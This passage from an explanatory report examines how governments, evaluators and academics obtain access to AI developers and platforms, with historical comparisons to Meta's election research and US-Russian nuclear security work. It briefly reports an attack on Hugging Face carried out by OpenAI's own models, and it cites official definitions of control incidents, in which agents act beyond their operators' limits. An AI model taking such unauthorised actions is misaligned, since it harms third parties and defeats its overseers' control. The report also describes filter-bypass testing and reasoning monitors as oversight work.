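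An employee who finds a dangerous fault is therefore safer telling the attorney general than asking an evaluator to look into it. California's attorney general would probably welcome such a report. His November lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. But most employees with a small doubt about a safeguard won't take it to a prosecutor.

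Developers and evaluators could protect these smaller conversations with an access agreement that allows staff to answer any question within the project's scope, lists the forbidden subjects, and bars the developer from punishing honest mistakes. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October that they would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Employees could rely on that assurance more easily if the agreement included it.

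## Government testing institutes: staff exchange without a right of entry

Government institutes that test AI models also need the developers' consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no legal right to enter a developer's offices or demand a model. Neither does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike most private evaluators, both institutes can consult colleagues elsewhere in government who hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks.

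### What developers hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American center in August 2024. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes the agreements as giving the center access to new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, but Meta did not. MeriTalk reports that by then the center had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

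According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary model's refusal to help plan an attack doesn't show whether it is able to help, and testing a version without safeguards helps evaluators find out. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

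All of this is access to models and information. NIST doesn't mention staff interviews, or the office space and access to internal systems that METR has at Anthropic. A government tester with an unrestricted model may learn more than METR about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. But that tester would not have found the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the fault was in the company's systems, not in the model.

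NIST announced the agreements without releasing their text. Outsiders therefore can't tell how early a developer must hand over a model, who decides whether to publish the results, or what happens if a developer withdraws.

The British institute's work with Google DeepMind began with testing and expanded in December 2025 to include joint research. Under a memorandum of understanding, DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two planned to publish together. Their subjects include how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how a model can harm a user's wellbeing while following instructions correctly. The arrangement gives the institute's researchers closer contact than a pre-launch test would, and material they could not produce themselves. It also makes them co-authors with a company they evaluate. If the two develop a monitoring method together and DeepMind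 adopts it, the institute will later have to judge a safeguard it helped design.

In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says its work with both institutes on dangerous capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse led to "concrete improvements in our systems". The claim is plausible because an evaluator who finds a way past a filter has to show the developer how it works, wait for a fix and try again, which goes much faster when the engineers answer questions. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting the relationship as productive. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs the payments that OpenAI offers its private assessors.

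### A testing framework kept from the public

In June 2026 President Trump gave the security agencies a larger part in testing through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told them to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". It also called for a voluntary scheme under which a developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together.

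Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give two days' access and stay within the order's terms. A developer that stays out of the scheme need not give any. The order also states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or government approval before release.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the date companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework had still not been released five weeks later.

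The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision, but the centres would provide a check on the government's test. The public might learn no more about the results than it does now.

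The civilian center has struggled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

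Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center had grown closer to the White House and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. The danger resembles access dependence, except that a government evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding may risk a budget or a career.

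In October the center, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents break their operator's limits by taking significant actions nobody told them to take. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to share such incidents and near-misses with the government, and to have outside evaluators assess their controls. The Hugging Face attack would fit the definition, although OpenAI could not have reported it until it realised its own models were responsible.

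### Staff who move between developers and government

Formal secondments between developers and the two institutes are either rare or undisclosed. The announced agreements provide for shared models and joint research, but do not identify any developer's employee working in an institute or government tester working in a company. American law is part of the reason, because the main federal programme for temporary staff exchanges covers universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments, but not commercial companies.

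In June 2025, the US Army commissioned several technology executives as part-time reserve officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. They kept their company jobs and were to advise on military technology. The arrangement gave nobody in government access to their companies.

Most people who move between the developers and the institutes do so by changing jobs. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the British institute and became its chief scientist. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the group from which METR grew, joined the American institute in 2024 as head of AI safety. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, went to Anthropic the following year. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, worked at Anthropic and then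 at the British institute before joining OpenAI.

The institutes would find it hard to work without people who have worked at developers. Few researchers have trained an advanced model, and most of them learned how at a developer. People with that experience know which records a training run leaves behind and which answers sound too neat. Developers may also be more willing to give an unrestricted model to someone whose judgement they already know.

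Having worked for a developer can also divide a tester's loyalties. The tester may still own shares in the company, have friends on the team under examination, or hope to return at a higher salary. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part in matters that affect their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. After they leave government, they may never represent anyone else before it in a specific matter that they handled personally and substantially. Neither rule bars a tester from taking a job with a company whose model he or she has just tested.

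Britain regulates officials' moves to industry through permission and waiting periods, which can last up to two years for senior officials. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 on condition that he did not lobby the government for them. That condition protects the government from a former minister's influence, but it would do little to stop a former researcher from sharing valuable knowledge of the tests.

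Strict conflict-of-interest rules disrupt small institutes most. Suppose only four of an institute's staff can run a demanding biological test, and two of them used to work for the developer whose model is being tested. If those two stand aside, the institute loses half the team until the test ends, so its managers will be tempted to grant exceptions. A less disruptive safeguard would be to publish each tester's previous employers and require testers to report any approach from a developer at once, so that managers could reassign them before the next evaluation.

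Contractors can also introduce conflicts of interest. In February 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI, whose main business is providing data to train AI models, as the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf. FedScoop reported that a developer could take the tests once and then decide whether to share the results with government institutes. If only the developers that did well shared their results, the government would see only good scores.

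Four months after that agreement, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Scale kept working with the government, and in October 2026 it published the partnership's first test, 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the questions must be new to the models, because models adapt to widely circulated tests. The results are reliable only if Scale keeps the questions from its customers and from Meta.

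### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Each company promised four layers of protection. The first is technical controls on its models, including measures to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks whether the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

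The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards among themselves, and the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A developer can therefore choose its evaluator, negotiate the scope and decide which rooms and records to open. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

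The president's backing still has some effect. A signatory with no outside evaluator would now struggle to explain why, and Meta, Google and xAI had made no comparable public promise before. But the Accord sets an easier standard than Altman's pledge earlier that month.

### Laws that can compel evidence

The European Union has gone furthest towards compelling access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe. If these aren't enough to show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and to the source code. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

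A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. No voluntary arrangement in the United States carries a comparable penalty.

Even so, the AI Act does not give the Commission's evaluators a right to enter a developer's premises, although European legislators included such a power in the Digital Services Act, their law on online platforms. The AI Act's powers also centre on models placed on the European market, so a prototype that a developer uses only internally, like the one in the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside them.

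| Measure | Who can obtain evidence | From when | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Framework finished in August 2026; no start date announced | None |
| White House Accord | An evaluator engaged by the developer | Signed in September 2026 | None |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
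| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Not in force | None unless Congress passes it |

American states have also begun to legislate on audits, and Illinois's requirement begins in 2028. Two California bills deal mainly with who may act as an auditor. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. The register would help developers and regulators find qualified auditors, but would not oblige anyone to give them access.

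A federal law could matter more. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill whose lead sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would place the development of the most advanced AI under federal oversight. It proposes independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that vary with the developer's size. A congressional watchdog would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry. Developers would have to report some incidents within 72 hours, including the loss of control of a model, even if nobody was harmed.

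The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules. It could therefore displace state requirements such as Illinois's, which would be a loss if the federal audits are weaker. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it had not advanced by early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January. Democrats take control of Congress that month, and some have already complained that the administration defers too much to technology companies (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*).

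The power to demand evidence gives a regulator more leverage even if it seldom uses that power, because a developer that refuses an informal request knows a formal demand may follow. The regulator must still know what evidence to ask for.

### When governments should do the work themselves

Lawmakers also have to decide whether public officials or private firms carry out the audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question by comparing nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including aircraft certification, medical software approval, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio device authorisation and financial auditing of companies.

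The researchers scored each industry on how severe and uncertain its risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the evidence was and how few companies dominated the market. Public bodies tended to do more of the checking where these scores were high. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials collect evidence alongside the plant's own staff and judge it themselves. Private parties do most of the checking of radio devices, which are numerous, relatively harmless and easy to test.

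Stein and colleagues derived a three-step procedure from these cases. A government first asks whether an audit is critical, meaning that the risks are serious or poorly understood, the claims are costly to verify, or the evidence is sensitive. If so, the auditor should be a public body or someone the public body appoints. The government then asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. If there are many routine audits to do, this favours private firms. Finally, the government picks the kind of auditor that best fits the answers to both questions.

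One recommendation for advanced AI is that public bodies take a direct part in tests that reach beyond a model's public interface, expose sensitive information and concern critical risks, such as those to national security. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could examine a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests through the public interface.

By this reasoning, testing an unrestricted model for knowledge of weapons is government work, and the American center already does it. METR's placement at Anthropic is harder to classify. A private group can reasonably review how a company manages its risks, but METR's staff also see unreleased models and secret information about them. Under the study's approach, that part of the job would go to officials or a government-appointed evaluator. Anthropic currently chooses the evaluator itself, though METR might well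 be the right choice.

The study did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked, as the researchers acknowledge. It describes how governments have divided the work and offers reasons for the division, but it can't establish that public audits prevent more accidents. It also rates public bodies as highly independent because they are subject to public scrutiny, but the public can scrutinise very little at a testing center that has stopped publishing.

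Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen of them. They call these figures rough and based them on industry revenue of $25 billion, which the industry has since exceeded. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the American center's $10 million would pay for 40 people and the British institute's budget for about 320. With a dozen people on each threat, the American center could study three threats at a time.

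## Meta's 2020 election study: academics working through company staff

A project at Meta has a longer record than the placements at AI developers, which are too recent for anyone to know whether their findings will hold up. In 2020 the company let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the American presidential election, while its own researchers handled the data. An independent observer followed the work for three years, and other scientists later challenged one of the main results.

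### Who did what

Meta's researchers started the project with Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Fifteen more academics joined the core team. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes how the work was divided. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. The lead academic authors had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not censor findings. The academics also registered their analysis plans before they had any data, which made it hard for anyone to switch to a more convenient question later.

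Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They also turned down temporary jobs at Meta, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* Academics who work with social media companies often accept such contracts because employees can use the raw data. Since the team had declined them, it had to leave individual users' data to Meta's staff. The academics worked on the code and could watch on a shared screen as it ran, but they received platform-wide figures only in aggregate.

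Outsiders who depend on a company for data also depend on its staff not to make mistakes. Facebook's staff made a serious mistake with data for Social Science One, a research consortium that the company had co-founded and to which the academics already had ties. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes how Facebook gave at least 110 of the consortium's researchers a dataset that wrongly left out almost half of its American users. Analyses of that dataset would have produced wrong answers even if the researchers' code was correct.

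### The chronological feed

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to decide which posts a user sees first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested what happens without it. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group of consenting users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ranked feed. The researchers recorded what both groups saw and did, and surveyed them about politics. One measure was affective polarization, roughly how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 (Cunningham, 2023).

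The participants were heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut use by about a fifth. On Facebook, it also increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, and reduced uncivil content by 43%. But the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes.

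In a second experiment on the same dates, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes and could rule out all but small effects, those below 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment would probably have detected any large effect that appeared within three months.

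Neither experiment can show how years of using Facebook had already affected people, as Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that showing people less like-minded content may not have the opposite effect of showing them more. A later study of the social network X, carried out without a company's direct involvement, suggests that such an asymmetry exists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on users' views, as it had on Facebook, but the researchers concluded that the algorithm could still shape attitudes and that the effects lasted after it was gone, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. They suspect that first exposure to an algorithm has a permanent effect, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026).

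### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's observer. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the studies rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy, but argued that they should not be a model for later collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". He explained his reasoning in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

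Meta had the advantage of knowing its own systems. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one episode that fits this description, the lead academics on a paper wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to supply it for individuals. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics mentioned wishing they'd had that data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team in the project was working with. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

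Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta provided virtually all the data the academics requested. Wagner's concern could still be justified, because the academics could request only data they knew about. He saw Meta's researchers freely offer suggestions about methods.

Meta also turned down some academics who wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarization. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that Meta could reject designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, unless building new features counted as impractical. The refusal meant that the project could test whether a chronological feed reduced polarization, but not whether an improved ranked feed would.

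The order of publication also favoured the company. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first. They had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. The early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. This order had innocent reasons too, because experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to it, but they could have started with the large paper on what information circulated on Facebook, which its lead author needed for a tenure case.

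The academics controlled the papers but not the publicity. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, one of its executives, before the papers appeared, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. The published statement said the studies added to evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did. *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation.

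Wagner's evidence is strongest on how the team worked, which he saw firsthand, and much weaker on what Meta's staff knew and kept to themselves. He proposed legal protection for platform researchers who tell outsiders more about their companies, which would help outsiders learn what he could not see.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

Around the 2020 election, Meta made temporary changes to Facebook that it called "break-glass" measures, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In September 2024, six researchers pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), as the letter is titled, counts 63 changes to the ranked feed, so the control group's feed changed while the experiment was running.

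Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records how often people viewed links to news sites. They found that the share of these views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes might therefore account for a considerable part of that difference.

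A rough calculation shows how much. If the amount of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's figure is about 59. The period of the fall covers the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% on those days and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's figure would otherwise have been about 68, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. If the changes had applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been 22%. Under either assumption, the ranked feed still contains less untrustworthy content, but its advantage is smaller than readers of the original paper would have thought.

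The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so these figures can't be exact. Bagchi and colleagues note this and add that a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the drop.

Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. They replied that they had warned readers that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had also said that the results might differ with another ranking system. Both points are fair answers to the claim that the experiment was worthless. But readers could not have learned from the warning about ranking systems that Meta had altered the one being tested.

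Later work by the same project supports the critics' main point. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues found that exposure to misinformation during the election generally dropped in periods of intense emergency moderation, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects", but that the team could not say which ones mattered.

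The dispute leaves the result on attitudes mostly intact for that feed in those months. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and nobody has shown that the emergency changes hid an effect on them, though the changes could have done so. The chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and these differences might have pushed people's attitudes in opposite directions. In an ordinary month, with a smaller gap in untrustworthy content, the balance could be different. The claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation is now much weaker, because it rests on a feed that Meta had temporarily changed to reduce misinformation.

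There is also no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study. The press had reported on the plans in October 2020, so the academics could have asked about them, but they would have needed dates, most of which are still secret. Jackson, who worked for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, says Meta gave the committee a full list, but a leaked memo he co-wrote describes only 12 of the 63 measures. Meta withdrew one measure against voter-fraud claims on 30 November and some measures against hate speech in early December. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed their participants in mid-November and again from 9 December, so Meta may have been running noticeably different feeds during the two surveys.

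The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta was not required to register changes to its product. If Meta had shared a dated log of those changes with the academics in confidence, they could have compared the weeks before and after each change. The log would not have required access to any user's data.

### Anthropic's conversation data

Anthropic tried a similar division of work in 2026, with its model doing much of what Meta's staff had done. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, published that August, describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, months before METR gained direct access to the company's internal systems. Each group wrote questions, such as whether the assistant disagreed with the user, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Software clustered similar answers and Claude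 described each cluster. The researchers received the descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations.

| | Meta's election study | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 17 academics, beginning with two who partnered with Meta's researchers | Three groups Anthropic already knew and trusted |
| Who handled raw data | Meta's researchers | Claude, on Anthropic's servers |
| Who paid | Meta paid for the study but not the academics | Anthropic paid for the analysis of Claude conversations |
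| Company's review rights | Designs, on legal, privacy or practical grounds | Privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy |
| Data released | De-identified data on participants | Grouped answers and counts |

Anthropic says the groups may publish findings that are inconvenient to it. Its right to protect confidential information could limit this, as it could in the embedded evaluators' contracts, but the removals it disclosed were small. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the answer groups in each study, and gave the researchers a reason each time. The Oxford figure excludes one question that Anthropic removed entirely because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading answers. The Oxford group could not read the conversations to check that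 decision.

The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, and that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them. The sample excluded business customers, so these figures apply to consumers. Only the Stanford group had published a full account by August.

The results depend on Claude's judgement. Anthropic checked the tool by hand and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. But it tested only questions about a conversation's topic, not questions about users' feelings or the model's behaviour, and the Oxford study covers both. Anthropic also warns that Claude will find a fault in almost any conversation if the question requires one, and tends to describe small faults in strong terms.

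Small error rates can badly distort the count of anything rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of 250,000 conversations contain a fault, and that Claude catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would flag 2,250 conversations correctly and 7,425 by mistake, so the reported rate would be nearly 4%, about four times the true rate. A researcher who read 100 of the flagged conversations would find that about 77 did not contain the fault, but would have no reason to doubt the rate after seeing only the total.

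The groups could partly test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users.

METR had a better check in its study of how much time Claude saves programmers. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI with known times from an earlier study, and found that they were correlated. This is useful evidence, but a correlation can hide a constant error. If Claude always estimated double the true time, every model would look twice as helpful as it was, but METR could still compare an older model with a newer one. The comparison would fail if people brought different tasks to the newer model and Claude's estimates for those tasks were off by a different amount.

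Anthropic chose the period of METR's study to include the release of a new model, so METR knew about at least one important change to the product during the study. Guess and colleagues did not know about the emergency measures while their study was under way.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check much of this work without raw data by comparing a paper with its registered plan, inspecting the code and repeating the calculations on whatever data the company releases. In Meta's case, an outside research organisation, NORC, helped collect the data. Nyhan and colleagues relied on a Facebook program that estimated each user's politics, but they could compare its estimates with what participants said about themselves.

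None of these checks shows whether the company supplied all the relevant data, or whether its product was behaving normally at the time. Bagchi and colleagues used a second dataset to find the problem with the ranked feed, but that dataset also came from Meta, which has not updated it since 2022. Researchers on tobacco or drugs can often produce their own data, as *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out, but social media companies control nearly all the data about their platforms.

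Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's feeds on X in real time without the platform's cooperation. Their experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, whereas Meta's help allowed experiments on more than 20,000 people for three months. A small independent study can still test a company's claims, because the company can't choose the questions or decide which data to tell researchers about.

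Private conversations with Claude are harder to study from outside, and there are good reasons not to let strangers read them. Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and in two weeks they could not. They tested whether the data was safe to release but did not check Claude's labels. To do that, researchers could recruit Claude users who agree to have their conversations read, then compare Claude's labels with those of human readers. The volunteers would not be typical, but their conversations would probably resemble Claude's ordinary traffic more closely than WildChat does.

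## Russian nuclear laboratories and Chinese AI developers: access across a rival border

American scientists who entered Russian nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s faced suspicion on both sides that they were working for a hostile state. The academics who studied Facebook could embarrass Meta, but they did not face that suspicion. Over two decades, the scientists still helped to secure a large amount of Russian uranium and plutonium, though many of the most sensitive buildings stayed closed to them. Evaluators who want to examine Chinese AI developers face a similar rivalry and have less to offer than the scientists did.

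### Visits and small contracts

American and Soviet weapons scientists first met face to face in 1988, in a joint experiment on measuring nuclear tests. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*, contacts made there and at treaty talks in Geneva led to visits in 1990 and 1991. Scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, visited their Russian counterparts in the closed cities of Sarov (then Arzamas-16) and Snezhinsk (then Chelyabinsk-70).

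In December 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, the American government feared that countries such as Iran and Iraq would hire Soviet weapons scientists. The energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his laboratory directors how to keep those scientists at home. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos, recalls in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of Los Alamos scientists, that he suggested asking the Russians. The Russian laboratory directors came to the United States in February 1992, and Hecker and the director of Livermore went to Russia at the end of the month.

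At Snezhinsk the four laboratories drafted a list of joint projects, from basic science to the control of nuclear material. Watkins approved the science almost at once but sent everything else through a slower review by several government departments. The scientists therefore started with generators that use explosives to produce very strong electric currents and magnetic fields, a subject both sides knew well and could discuss fairly freely.

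When a Los Alamos team arrived in June 1992, the director of the Russian laboratory at Sarov told them that Americans made promises and delivered nothing, and that this would be their last visit unless it produced something substantive. By that Friday the two sides had agreed on two sets of experiments. Under contracts signed that October, Los Alamos paid $100,000 for a test at Sarov and another $100,000 for five Russian generators to use in New Mexico. In the early 1980s, Los Alamos had spent nearly $300,000 copying one such generator.

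Los Alamos paid the Russians from its own research budget. It paid only on delivery, so critics in Washington could not complain that an advance had been misused. It did not track how the Russians spent the money, so they did not have to open their accounts.

The first joint experiment took place at Sarov in September 1993. A month earlier, Russian technicians had surrounded the American visitors and bumped into anyone who moved even twenty feet from the generator. In October eight Russians ran experiments behind the security fence at Los Alamos. The laboratories then signed a general contract, capped at $2 million, under which they could start a new project with a task order as short as two pages.

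### From a mock-up to real uranium

Negotiations between the governments on protecting nuclear material moved much more slowly. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused until January 1995 to let the official American programme into sites with material that could be used directly in a weapon. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), compared the official programme with the laboratories' effort. By the end of fiscal year 1995, the official programme had spent $3.8 million of the $59.2 million it had committed in four former Soviet countries, or about 6%. The laboratories had spent $14.3 million of $17.1 million, or 84%, and had improved controls at five Russian facilities.

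The comparison is somewhat unfair to the official programme, which also had to secure audit rights, buy American goods where it could, and help governments write regulations. GAO had also found that the official programme's spending figures could badly understate the work done. Defense officials objected that the two programmes were complementary, and most of the laboratories' money came from the defense budget. Still, the laboratories gained access to weapons-usable material, while the official programme was confined to a production line for low-enriched uranium, which nobody can use in a bomb without enriching it further.

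According to *Doomed to Cooperate*, a Physics Today review of Hecker's history of the collaboration, the laboratories turned to nuclear security once the scientific work had built trust. In June 1994 a Los Alamos team signed six contracts at Sarov in two days. Five were for parts of a computerised control system, and the sixth was for a demonstration that combined them.

*Russian-American MPC&A* (Augustson and Phillips, 1996) describes the demonstration. Workers identified themselves by palm, badge and number. Two material handlers and a security officer had to be present to open a room. The system recognised each container by its bar code and radiation pattern, and sounded an alarm if a container took too long to reach the next room. The Russians designed and built all of it, with American money, advice and equipment.

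The demonstration was easier to accept because it protected no real nuclear material. The Americans didn't need to see a storage site in use, and Russian officials could judge the technology before deciding whether to let anyone install it. In May 1995 the minister had the demonstration moved to a conference room next to his office in Moscow, where more than a hundred visitors from both countries saw it in one day.

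Meanwhile the laboratories had begun protecting real material at less secret sites. One was the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which the ministry no longer controlled. GAO staff who visited in March 1995 showed no identification when they entered a site there that held several hundred kilograms of weapons-usable material, and the only guard in the building was unarmed. At another Kurchatov building, the joint teams cleared trees, put up fences and installed sensors and cameras. At a civilian reactor centre in Obninsk, they began putting bar codes on tens of thousands of uranium and plutonium disks, each small enough for a thief to pocket.

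The Russian navy inspected the Kurchatov work in February 1996 and then signed its own contracts through the institute, which had designed the reactors for the navy's ships. The navy may have found it easier to admit Americans who had already worked with a Russian partner it trusted.

### The buildings that stayed closed

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) gives the fullest count of the places the Americans had gained access to. By then the Department of Energy had merged the two programmes and identified 252 buildings that needed better security.

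| Type of site | Buildings | With complete or partial new systems | Closed to American teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 89 | 59 | 11 |
| Naval fuel | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| Weapons laboratories | 127 | 32 | 93 |
| Total | 252 | 115 | 104 |

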